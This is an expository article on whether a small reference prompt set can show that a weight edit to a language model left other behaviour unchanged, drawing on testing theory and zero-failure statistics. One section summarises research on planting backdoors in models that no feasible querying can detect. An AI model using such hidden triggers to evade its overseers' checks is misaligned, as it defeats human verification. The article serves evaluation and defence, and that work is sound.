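# How much can a reference prompt set certify that a weight edit changed nothing else?

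## What a reference prompt check measures and what it is taken to show

A language model takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted. Developers sometimes want to change one thing about a trained model without retraining it from scratch, such as correcting a fact, removing dangerous knowledge, or stopping the model from lying when asked to. A weight edit is any change to a trained model's weights meant to alter one such behaviour. Some edits use a formula that gives the new weights directly, and others use a short round of further training on narrow material.

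That definition doesn't limit what else changes. Weights that help produce one answer also help produce unrelated ones, so changing them to alter one answer can disturb others. Developers therefore need a way to estimate an edit's specificity, or locality, which is how well it leaves non-target behaviour alone. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which developers run the edited model on held-out prompts, check that the target behaviour is gone and unrelated skills remain, and ship the edit if the results look satisfactory.

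Developers often use a reference check to test whether an edit has affected unrelated skills. They run the original and edited models on a fixed list of ordinary prompts, called the reference prompt set, and measure how much the two models' predictions differ. The edit passes if the difference is below a threshold.

### Who uses such checks

Knowledge editing replaces one stored fact with another. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an edit to GPT-2-medium that moves the Louvre to Rome. After the edit, a prompt about Obama's birthplace also gets the answer "Rome" if it mentions the Louvre first. The benchmark used at the time compared only the probabilities of the old and new answers, so its score did not reflect a jump in the probability of "Vatican". The paper instead compares the whole next-token distribution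 before and after the edit, on prompts about neighbouring facts.

Unlearning tries to remove a body of knowledge, and the comparison with the original model is often part of the training itself. *CALIBURN* (2026) describes a widely used formulation in which one part of the objective pushes the model to forget, while another penalises any difference from the original model on a set of text to be retained. Passing a later check on that same text is therefore weak evidence that the edit changed nothing else, because the model was trained to match the original there.

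Other edits suppress a behaviour. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rescales 4% of the weights in each matrix so that the model resists orders to lie. It kept a candidate edit only if, among other conditions, the edited model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, stayed under 1.15 times the original's. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the actual next word. A limit on perplexity is a looser test than comparing the two models directly, because better predictions in one place can offset worse ones in another.

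Compression stores the weights at lower precision, or drops some of them, to save memory. It is not a weight edit in the sense above, because it isn't meant to change any behaviour. But people who compress models run the same check, and much of what researchers know about how the check behaves comes from their work.

### The check, step by step

For reference prompts, developers tend to use harmless instructions from a public collection or passages of encyclopaedia text. The set can be very small. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) used eight prompts to check models with a deliberately planted change.

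Next, both models read the same text, called the supplied text, so that their predictions can be compared position by position. If each model wrote its own continuation, the two continuations would soon differ, and the models would then be predicting from different text. The supplied text may be the prompt alone, as in Tanveer's check. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) mostly has the original model write its most probable answer to each prompt, then gives that answer to both models. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, tend to get stuck repeating themselves when they write this way, so Felicio gives them the real continuation of a Wikipedia passage instead.

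At each position the two models now give two probability distributions over the same vocabulary. Call the original's *p* and the edited model's *q*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between them is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

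Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, "Paris" and "Rome", and an edit moved their probabilities from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.80 and 0.20. Then KL = 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.80) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.20) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.044 nats, so the order matters. Reference checks usually put the original model first, which weights each token by its probability under that model.

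The sum often leaves out most of the vocabulary. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) keeps only the ten tokens that the original model ranks highest. Felicio keeps 64 and lumps the rest together, and finds that the full sum is larger by a median factor of 1.003. The shortcut therefore makes little difference for compressed models. But if an edit promoted a token from outside the short list, the sum would reflect the change only through the probability that the listed tokens lose.

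Rounding can make a reference check report a KL of zero even when an edit has changed the model's outputs. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested the KL functions of PyTorch, the standard software library for this work, and found them least reliable when the two distributions are close, which is what a reference check is meant to confirm. For two lightly compressed copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, run in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual function understated the mean KL by 19.0% and 4.4% and returned impossible negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of tokens. With the default averaging option, it reported exactly zero. Computing the divergence from the models' raw scores, before the software rounds them into probabilities, removed the error.

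The next step is to combine thousands of values into one, which can be done in several ways. Suppose one prompt has 10 positions with a KL of 0.05 each, and another has 90 positions with a KL of 0.001 each. Pooling all the positions gives a mean of 0.0059. Averaging within each prompt and then across the two prompts gives 0.0255, because the short prompt counts as much as the long one. Taking the worst prompt's average gives 0.05. With a threshold of 0.01, the edit passes if the positions are pooled but fails under the other two methods.

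Tanveer uses the strict version, which averages over positions within each prompt and requires the largest of the eight averages to be below 0.01. Even then, averaging over a long prompt can hide a large change at a single position.

Finally, there is no agreed threshold. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) accepts values up to 0.1, ten times Tanveer's limit, when it removes the internal direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The shift from 0.90 to 0.80 in the example above would pass under the 0.1 limit but fail Tanveer's test.

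Some evidence supports the smaller number. Helcig and colleagues added random noise to the weights of six models and found that all of them kept their benchmark accuracy as long as KL stayed below 0.01. But random noise disturbs the whole model at once, so this limit may not carry over to a weight edit, which is a deliberate change to one thing. The significance of a given KL also depends on the setting. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025), a KL of 0.1 bits per byte of text is a substantial difference between neighbouring checkpoints of one training run but a minor one between models of different types.

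### Top-1 agreement

KL values are hard to read, so many checks also report top-1 agreement, the percentage of positions at which both models rank the same next token first. If both models always picked their most probable token, they would make the same choice at those positions.

KL and top-1 agreement can give different impressions of the same edit. In the example above, KL was 0.037 nats, but "Paris" remained the top token, so top-1 agreement was perfect. If the probabilities of the two leading tokens instead move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, KL is only 0.0008 nats, but the top token changes. Top-1 agreement misses any shift that leaves the top token unchanged, and it counts the reversal of a near-tie as a full disagreement. Some ties are artefacts of the number format. Felicio found that in a common 16-bit format, the two leading tokens had exactly equal scores at a median of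 1.16% of steps.

Across 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models, Felicio found that the share of top tokens that change grows roughly with the square root of KL, but the conversion factor varies fourfold between models and texts. This variation is largely due to averaging. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a few tokens account for most of the divergence, so the same mean KL goes with fewer changed top tokens than it does on natural prose. Felicio also compared compression methods measured on different models and texts, where the rates of changed top tokens were at least 10% apart. In 11% of these comparisons, the method with the lower KL changed more top tokens. KL figures are therefore hard to compare unless they are reported with the text and averaging rule used.

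### One token, supplied text, or whole answers

Some checks measure only the first token of the answer. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compute the KL divergence at the last token of the question, where the model predicts the first token of its reply. They leave out later tokens because those partly measure fluency. Once the model has written "Massachusetts", "Institute of Technology" follows easily whatever the question was. They acknowledge that a single position cannot capture longer-range dependencies or other valid ways of answering.

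How closely an edited model matches the original can depend greatly on whether a check compares the first token of the answer or the rest. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) compares original models with versions edited by ROME, a method that rewrites one fact through a small change to a single layer. On Llama-3-8B, the two versions never agreed on the first token, which is unsurprising because the edit had worked on these prompts. When both had to start from the same first token, they agreed on 54.1% of the tokens that followed. A check of only one part of the answer would have missed the result in the other.

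Checks on every position of a supplied text gather far more data per prompt, but the edited model never continues from its own output. If it would have chosen a different fifth word, the check records one disagreement and then returns to the supplied text, so it doesn't examine what the edited model would have written next.

Comparing complete answers removes that limitation, but a person or an automated judge then has to assess what the two models write. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) uses a win rate, the share of cases in which the unlearned model's reply is judged better than the original model's on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

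Testing written answers as well as multiple-choice ones can change the verdict. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares twelve unlearning methods. Those that drive the model's outputs away from the unwanted text scored about as well as another family of methods on multiple-choice questions, but substantially worse when the model had to answer in its own words. Picking an option is close to a one-token task, so the multiple-choice scores didn't reflect the damage to the model's writing.

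### The case for the check

The check takes far less compute than running benchmarks. In the procedure described in the manual of llama.cpp, a popular program for running compressed models (Debian's hosted copy), the user records the original model's outputs once and then compares each new version with the recording. The file is large, 37 GiB for Llama 3 on the WikiText-2 test set, but the original does not have to be run again. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) notes that volunteers have published hundreds of compressed versions of a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and that running a full benchmark suite on every candidate takes a lot of compute.

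The check also needs no correct answers, which is an advantage because an unedited model often fails to give them. Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard test set for knowledge edits. Its replies agreed with the official answers about a third of the time, and only 0.5% of those replies matched the official wording. A test scored against those answers would mostly measure what the model never knew or would have phrased differently.

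Using the original model as the standard avoids the problem and also catches changes that cancel out in a total score. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) distinguishes capability metrics, such as the percentage of correct answers, from distance metrics, which count departures from the original in either direction. If a model loses fifty right answers and gains fifty others, its accuracy stays the same even though a hundred answers have changed.

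The check also exposes damage large enough to fail any sensible threshold. For example, one of the ten editing methods that Liu and colleagues compared, RLedit, left Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a KL of 5.62 on questions unrelated to the edits and a top-1 agreement of 2.57%.

The evidence is more mixed for smaller changes. Nikolić and colleagues found that higher KL correlated strongly with lower benchmark scores among badly degraded compressed models (rank correlations of −0.80 and −0.94 in two groups of models). Among versions close to the original, the correlation was zero in one group and statistically insignificant in the other. Fourteen variants of the measurement, including top-1 agreement, gave the same result.

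Benchmark scores depend on whether changed answers got better or worse, and KL carries little information about that. KL still tracked how many answers changed, even among the near-identical versions, strongly in one group (0.94) and moderately in the other (0.55). That count matters more for a reference check, which is meant to show whether an edit left other behaviour alone.

### Three claims that a pass is used to support

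If an edit passes, the narrowest conclusion is that the outputs on these prompts barely changed. The check measures this directly, and the conclusion is sound if the arithmetic is right and the averaging rule is stated. Tanveer draws only this conclusion, and says that passing is not a statistical test of equivalence and does not ensure that complete answers stay the same or that task performance is preserved.

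A broader conclusion is that outputs on similar prompts rarely change. Helcig and colleagues lean towards this conclusion when they use an average over a calibration set to call a compressed model "distribution-lossless", meaning that its next-token distribution is practically indistinguishable from the original's. Such a conclusion generalises from a sample to a population, so it requires a named population, prompts drawn from it in a way that does not favour the edit, and enough prompts to have a fair chance of catching a rare change. Eight prompts that a developer picked by hand meet none of these conditions, even if the measured KL is very small.

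The broadest conclusion is that the edit changed no other behaviour on any input. Few people state this in full, but words like "surgical" imply it. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* says that a low KL on harmless prompts "ensures that the intervention is surgical", and its validation set held 32 harmless instructions. The claim covers every input the model could receive, including rare phrasings, long conversations and strings that no ordinary user would type. A larger sample of ordinary prompts does not by itself establish this, because the edit may have changed behaviour only on inputs unlike those prompts. Uddin and colleagues object that testing answers the question only for the inputs tested.

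## What testing theory requires of a test set

Software testers face the same problem, because a program usually has far more possible inputs than anyone can run. They test some of them and then have to decide what a clean result implies about the rest. Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky (1982) note that testing by execution can guarantee a program is correct only if it covers every possible input, which is rarely practical. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 10^51 possible prompts of exactly ten tokens.

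### Adequacy criteria

A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding whether a test set is thorough enough. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), define it as a function of the program *p*, its specification *s* (a statement of what the program should do) and the test set *t*. In the simplest version, the function gives a yes or no:

C(p, s, t) ∈ {true, false}

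This version works as a stopping rule, because testers can keep adding tests until the value becomes true. The other version gives a degree of adequacy:

C(p, s, t) ∈ [0, 1]

Statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute, is a common example. If a program has 200 statements and the tests execute 150 of them, the degree is 0.75. A team that requires at least 0.9 is using the degree as a stopping rule and must write more tests.

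Zhu and colleagues point out that a test set's adequacy doesn't depend on whether the program's outputs were correct. A program can pass every test in a set that covers a tenth of its code. The threshold in a reference check, such as 0.01 nats, is a pass mark for the edit, applied to the model's outputs. Lowering it to 0.001 makes the check stricter without making the prompt set any more adequate.

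A fixed list of harmless prompts is therefore a test set without an adequacy criterion. The developer stops testing because the list has ended, and uses the same list whether the edit corrects a fact or removes a behaviour, whereas an adequacy criterion as defined above can depend on both the program and its specification.

Developers could judge the test set against a criterion. Some criteria measure which internal parts of a program the tests exercise, and neuron coverage applies that idea to networks by counting the neurons that a test set activates. Another criterion is mutation score, the share of deliberately introduced, behaviour-changing faults that the test set detects. A third is whether the tests resemble the inputs that users will send. A list of ordinary prompts seems closest to this third criterion, but to meet it a developer would have to describe the expected use and sample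 prompts from it.

Even a representative sample of expected use can be a poor test set if some failures do much more harm than others. Zhu and colleagues report a result by Tsoukalas and colleagues (1993) on how to divide tests among kinds of input. When the tests find no failures, the best division is in proportion to each kind's probability multiplied by the harm a failure there would do. Suppose 99% of a model's traffic is casual conversation and 1% is questions about drug doses, where an unwanted change does 100 times as much harm. The products are 0.99 and 1.00, so about half the prompts should concern doses, compared with about 1% in a sample of traffic.

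Passing a test set that meets a criterion still doesn't show that an edit changed nothing else. Zhu and colleagues concede that the exact relationship between a particular criterion and the correctness of software that passes the tests remains unclear.

### Reliability and validity

In 1975 Goodenough and Gerhart, in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, asked what a criterion would need in order for a passed test to prove that a program has no errors. Their answer has two parts, which Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, writes out in formal logic. Say that a test set succeeds if the program behaves correctly on every input in it. Then a criterion is

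- **reliable** if all the test sets that satisfy it agree, so that either all of them succeed or all of them fail;
- **valid** if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion fails.

If a criterion is both valid and reliable, a single successful test set that satisfies it proves the program correct. Suppose such a set succeeds but the program has an error. Validity means that some other set satisfying the criterion fails. But reliability means that all sets satisfying the criterion give the same result, so the program can't have an error.

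Suppose an edit has changed a model's answers to questions in Welsh and nothing else outside its target. The criterion "any eight prompts from this list of English instructions" is reliable, because the model passes every such set, but it isn't valid, because none of those sets can reveal the change. The criterion "any eight prompts in any language" is valid, because some sets include a Welsh question and reveal the change, but it is unreliable, because sets without one miss it.

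According to Zhu and colleagues, Weyuker and Ostrand showed in 1980 that every criterion is valid, reliable or both for any given program. If a criterion isn't valid, the program passes every test set that satisfies it, so all the sets agree and the criterion is reliable. Several lists of harmless prompts could therefore agree because the edit changed nothing else, or because they all miss the same change.

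It is difficult to get both properties at once. Howden's *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* (1976) uses "reliable" in a stronger sense, for a test set that reveals an error whenever the program contains one. The paper proves that no mechanical procedure can produce such a set for every program. A reliable set always exists, because if the program has an error, one input that triggers it is enough. But a procedure that could find a reliable set for every program would also decide whether every program is correct, and no algorithm can do that.

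This result doesn't rule out a reliable test set for a single language model. A model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and running them all would in principle show whether the edit changed anything else. But there are 10^51 prompts of just ten tokens, so a developer can run only a short list and needs some other reason to generalise from its results.

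Bougé, following Weyuker and Ostrand, calls such a reason a uniformity hypothesis. The hypothesis is that inputs fall into groups, and that a program that is right on one member of a group is right on all of them. Running the tests cannot establish this, so it needs a separate argument. For prompts, the obvious groups are topics or tasks, but the edit that made a model place the Louvre in Rome shows that a model can be right on one prompt in such a group and wrong on another. The edited model gave the wrong birthplace for Obama when the prompt also mentioned the Louvre, so a developer who tested only the plain question would have missed the change.

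### The specification a reference check assumes

Reliability and validity both assume there is a way to tell whether an output is correct. A reference check uses the original model as the standard, and the implied specification is "same as before, except on the target".

Regression testing checks whether a modification to a program has broken anything. Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, set out when comparing the modified program's output with the old version's is enough to find faults. They start with tests on which the old program gave the correct output, then remove obsolete tests, whose input or expected output is no longer right under the new specification. Every remaining test should give the same output as before, so a different output reveals a fault.

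A reference check meets the requirement of correct old outputs by definition, because it treats whatever the original model did as correct.

Identifying obsolete tests is harder, because the developer has to know which prompts should get new answers after the edit. If an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, the answer to "Which city is the Louvre in?" should change. The instruction to change one fact doesn't settle whether the answers should also change for questions about the nearest metro station or about which French museum has the most visitors. Rothermel and Harrold remark that testers cannot effectively judge whether results are correct without a way to identify obsolete tests.

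Lists of harmless prompts avoid the problem by staying far from the target. For example, an edit to the Louvre's location clearly shouldn't change the answer to a request for a pancake recipe. But these lists leave prompts close to the target untested, so a pass supports no conclusion about them.

### Using one list for many edits

A fixed list is convenient partly because developers can reuse it for the next edit. *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) gives a reason to be careful about such reuse. One of its proposed axioms for adequacy criteria holds that a test set can be adequate for one program and inadequate for another that computes the same function.

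Suppose two programs both sort lists of numbers correctly. One uses the same method for every list, while the other switches to a different method above 1,000 items. A test set of short lists exercises all of the first program but only part of the second. The tester doesn't know in advance that both programs give the same correct output on every input, so the test set should be judged by whether it could have exposed the mistakes the programmer might have made, and the second program has more places for them.

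Edits with the same target can have different side effects. To make a model place the Louvre in Rome, one developer might rewrite a single layer, and another might fine-tune the whole model on a few hundred sentences about Rome. The single-layer edit might mainly disturb prompts that mention the Louvre, while the fine-tuning might also affect the model's general writing style. A prompt set that tests one edit fairly could therefore be a poor test of the other.

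How much this matters depends on what the prompt list is for. Weyuker's axioms concern criteria based on a program's internal structure. A criterion based only on expected use treats the two sorting programs alike, so it violates the axiom by design. A prompt list that properly samples expected use remains representative after any edit, but if the list is meant to exercise whatever the edit disturbed, the developer has to justify it again for each edit.

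The axioms have also drawn criticism. Weyuker found that only two of the five criteria she examined satisfied all of them, but Zhu and colleagues argue that the axioms cannot distinguish between most criteria. They cite Zweben and Gourlay (1989), in *Comments, with reply, on "Axiomatizing software test data adequacy" by E.J. Weyuker*, among those who doubted that axioms could usefully compare criteria. This objection applies to ranking criteria by axiom, which the sorting example doesn't depend on.

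The central axiom in Weyuker's system is monotonicity, which means that adding tests to an adequate set leaves it adequate. Ordinary software testing has a closely related property: a failed test stays failed however many others the tester adds. A reference check that averages over prompts lacks this property. Suppose one of ten prompts has a KL of 0.2 and the other nine have a KL of zero. The mean is 0.02, so the edit fails at a threshold of 0.01. If the developer adds twenty more unaffected prompts, the mean falls to 0.0067 and the same edit passes. Tanveer's rule of judging by the worst prompt keeps the property.

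### Rerunning only the tests that a change could affect

Software engineers with a large collection of tests often want to rerun only those that a change could affect, which is called regression test selection. Rothermel and Harrold call a test modification-traversing if it runs new or changed code, or used to run code since deleted. If everything apart from the code stays the same, any other test must give the same output as before, so engineers can skip it. Their paper *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997) presents a method that chooses tests by comparing maps of the possible paths through the old and new programs. It proves that the method is safe under certain conditions, meaning that it leaves out no test that could reveal a fault.

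A method like this would be of little use for weight edits to a dense network. It could prove that an edit left a prompt unchanged only if the prompt didn't use the edited weights, and nearly every prompt uses nearly every weight. Each layer multiplies its representation of every token by whole matrices of weights, so every prompt uses any matrix that an edit alters. Given 1,000 prompts, the method would select all 1,000 as possibly affected. It would save no time and wouldn't show which prompts were most at risk.

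Some prompts don't use all of a model's weights. A model's input embedding table has one row of numbers for each token, and a prompt uses only the rows for the tokens it contains. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so an edit to one sub-network can leave some short prompts unaffected. A longer prompt is more likely to use the edited sub-network.

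Everything except the weights must also stay the same, because language models can give slightly different outputs when the hardware or the grouping of requests changes, even if the weights don't. Comparing a model with itself, known as a null test, shows how large this effect is.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, faced the same obstacle with robot controllers assembled from separately trained modules for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. Analysing the code cannot show how a retrained module's behaviour has changed, so they have to measure whether skipping a test is safe. They tried testing the new module alone instead of rerunning the full task. In 48 updates to a two-armed peg-in-hole task, testing the module alone agreed with a strict before-and-after comparison of success rates 75% of the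 time, as did rerunning the full task with a tolerance of five percentage points. When they tested the module alone first and reran the full task only in close cases, agreement rose to 81.25% with half the effort of always rerunning it.

On the same task, one version of a module was far better than the others, but Qin and colleagues found that measures of the distance between the modules' behaviour did not identify it. Small robot controllers differ greatly from language models, but the finding is a reason not to assume that the size of a behavioural difference in a reference check indicates its importance.

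### Changes that no feasible search would find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that there are changes no choice of prompts can be expected to expose. Their theorem assumes, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they do, an adversary can alter a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that nobody with query access to the original and altered versions can feasibly find even one input on which they differ. The adversary keeps a secret key and can use it to produce such inputs at will.

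A longer list doesn't help detect such a change, and neither does choosing each new prompt based on earlier results. The theorem covers every search method that runs in time polynomial in the problem's size. An exhaustive search would still succeed but would take far too long.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove the theorem only for classifiers. Predicting the next token is also a choice among categories, but they don't extend the proof to models that write text. The theorem also allows the altered model to have a different architecture from the original, so it doesn't establish that new values for a language model's existing weights could hide a change equally well. Finally, it covers only people who can query the models but not read their weights. Someone who reads the weights might notice that the model has been altered, though they still couldn't feasibly find an input that reveals the difference.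 The paper also constructs changes that stay hidden from people who can read all the weights, but only for two simple types of network with one hidden layer, and under different assumptions.

A reference check can still support narrower conclusions despite the theorem. Inputs that expose the change must be extremely rare in ordinary data, because otherwise random sampling would find them. The altered classifier is therefore about as accurate as the original. A developer who ran a reference check on it would be right to conclude that ordinary outputs had barely changed, but wrong to extend that conclusion to every input.

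The theorem concerns an adversary who designs the change so that nobody can find it. When an honest developer corrects a fact, any side effects come from weights that several behaviours share. The theorem does not imply that these effects are hard to find, so a search that would be hopeless against the adversary may work well here.

A small sample can still miss unintended side effects. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that checks a loan classifier on randomly chosen applications. These spot-checks miss unexpected behaviour on rare inputs, whether or not anyone put it there deliberately. Unlearning can also hide side effects unintentionally, when it trains the model to match the original's outputs only on the retained text.

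Honest developers also have information that the theorem's observer lacks: the purpose of the edit, the data behind it, and both sets of weights. Someone who downloads an edited model from a stranger may have only the new weights and a report that the model passed a reference check, and passing doesn't show whether the editor was honest.

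## How much change a passing result can hide, in numbers

Random prompts have a fair chance of exposing a common side effect if the developer isn't trying to hide it. That chance depends on how many prompts the developer runs, and it is simple to calculate.

### The zero-failure bound

The developer first decides what counts as a change, for example a KL above 0.01 when averaged over a prompt's positions. Let *p* be the true share of changed prompts among all the non-target prompts that matter. A random prompt is unchanged with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that *n* independent random prompts are all unchanged is

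(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For eight prompts, 0.05^(1/8) is 0.688, so the bound is about 31%. An edit that changed three prompts in ten would pass an eight-prompt check about 6% of the time, and an edit that changed one in ten would pass 43% of the time. The table shows the bound for lists of different lengths and the chance that each list misses changes of a given frequency.

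| Random prompts, none changed | Upper bound on share changed (95%) | Chance of missing a change in 1 prompt in 100 | In 1 in 1,000 | In 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 92% | 99% | 99.999% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 72% | 97% | 99.997% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% | 37% | 99.9% |

The 95% describes the method. If an edit changed more than 31% of prompts, fewer than 5% of random eight-prompt lists would show no change. The probability that a particular edit changed less than 31% is a different quantity, because it also depends on how likely the edit was to do damage in the first place. The 31% figure is a simple equivalence bound, the largest change still compatible with finding no difference.

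For longer lists, the bound is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this shortcut to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For eight prompts, the shortcut gives 37.5%, which is too high.

A clean result on a few hundred random prompts is good evidence against common changes. If an edit changed 1% of prompts, 299 random prompts would bring the chance of missing the change below 5%. If it changed 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests and objects to the view that clean results are nearly worthless.

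Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should shift someone's belief between two possible rates. The shift is smaller when changes are rarer. With 520 prompts, a clean result favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of almost 14, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Someone who began with even odds between the two lower rates would end at about 56 to 44.

### Changes too rare to sample

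A test of 1,000 random prompts has a 99.9% chance of missing a change that affects one prompt in a million. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about three million prompts. Such a rare change can still matter in a widely used model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models handle each day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-million change would alter about 1,000 answers daily.

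Engineers met the same difficulty when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli start from the same formula and consider a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.1 million years to see one failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

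These figures assume the system receives ten inputs a second and each test takes as long as real use. If the system received one input a month and each test still took a tenth of a second, the testing would take 16 days. The difficulty therefore depends on how many inputs the system receives in use relative to how many the testers can run. A popular language model receives far more prompts than any reference set contains, although few people would demand aircraft-level reliability from it.

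Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then after *t₀* hours of failure-free running, the probability of a further *t* hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When *t* equals *t₀*, this is one half. By the same reasoning, a developer who has seen 1,000 unchanged prompts and has no other information should expect roughly even odds of seeing a changed one in the next 1,000.

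Developers usually have other information. They may know that the edit was small, or that earlier edits by the same method caused no complaints. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that an estimate should use all of it, and that deliberately cautious upper bounds can lead to worse decisions later. A developer's best estimate after eight clean prompts could reasonably be far below 31%.

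In that case most of the confidence comes from the earlier belief and little from the eight prompts. Littlewood and Strigini argue that an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing begins. They insist that such a belief needs a scientific foundation. A method's track record is a weak foundation when it is short. Under their formula for *n* successes in *n* attempts, (n + 1)/(n + 2), eight harmless edits would justify a 90% expectation that the ninth will be harmless. If the developer judged those eight edits harmless only because they passed the same short check, even 90% is too high.

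*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors specify only part of their prior beliefs and take the least favourable result among all complete sets of beliefs consistent with that part. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out such worst cases for the probability that software will keep running without failure.

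The original model's good record does not automatically transfer to the edited model. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about bug fixes, since a bad fix can do unlimited harm to a program that had been reliable. They see no way to gain confidence that a fix introduced no new fault except to run the fixed program for a long time without a failure arising from the fix. The same applies to a weight edit, because months of trouble-free use before the edit are evidence about the old weights.

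The limit on what testing can show depends on how much failure-free testing is feasible, and faster computers have raised it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a later article in which they complain that readers had credited them with hard numerical limits they never proposed. They add that as testing becomes easier, other doubts start to matter more, such as whether the testing equipment is trustworthy. If a developer ran a million random prompts without seeing a change, the bound would be three in a million, and the main doubt would then be whether the prompts were truly random.

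Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small sample. For each test query they estimate the probability of an undesired output, even if none appeared, and then project the trend in the ten highest values to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. A developer could try the same with the largest KL values in a reference check. But the method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues warn that a test set may be too small to capture the most extreme cases. If an edit affects only one rare kind of prompt, the KL values on other prompts contain no trend to project.

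### When the bound applies

The zero-failure bound holds only if the developer draws the prompts at random from those that matter, counts prompts rather than tokens, and has not used the same prompts to choose the edit. Hand-picked lists often break all three conditions.

Someone who writes eight harmless prompts from memory will probably include a recipe and a poem, but probably not a pasted error log or a half-finished message in two languages. The formula requires that every prompt had the proper chance of being selected, and nobody knows what the chances were here. Curated lists can also be narrow. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries, using a measure of shared vocabulary. Prompts within the public sets had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but 0.057 to the real queries. Lists of harmless prompts may well be closer to ordinary use,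 but a developer would have to measure that.

Narrowness matters because model failures can cluster on very specific inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on about 100,000 variations of each of several school mathematics problems. In a problem about a juggler's coloured balls, 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A test set that used only halves and quarters would have missed most of those failures, however large it was. These models were unedited, and the side effects of edits may not cluster in the same way.

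No bound carries over to kinds of prompt that the list never samples, unless some assumption connects them to the kinds it does sample. Kaur argues this by supposing a model that misbehaves only on one kind of prompt, which is almost absent from the test but makes up almost all of real use. The model will pass the test and still misbehave nearly all the time in use.

By the same reasoning, the bound for all traffic can't fall below the share of traffic that the prompt set doesn't sample. Suppose 90% of a model's traffic is in English, the other 10% is in other languages, and the developer tests 1,000 random English prompts and finds no change. At 95% confidence, the edit changed the model's output on at most 0.3% of English prompts, but it could have changed the output on every prompt in the other languages. The bound for all traffic is therefore 0.9 × 0.3% + 10%, or about 10.3%, and testing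 more English prompts can't bring it below 10%.

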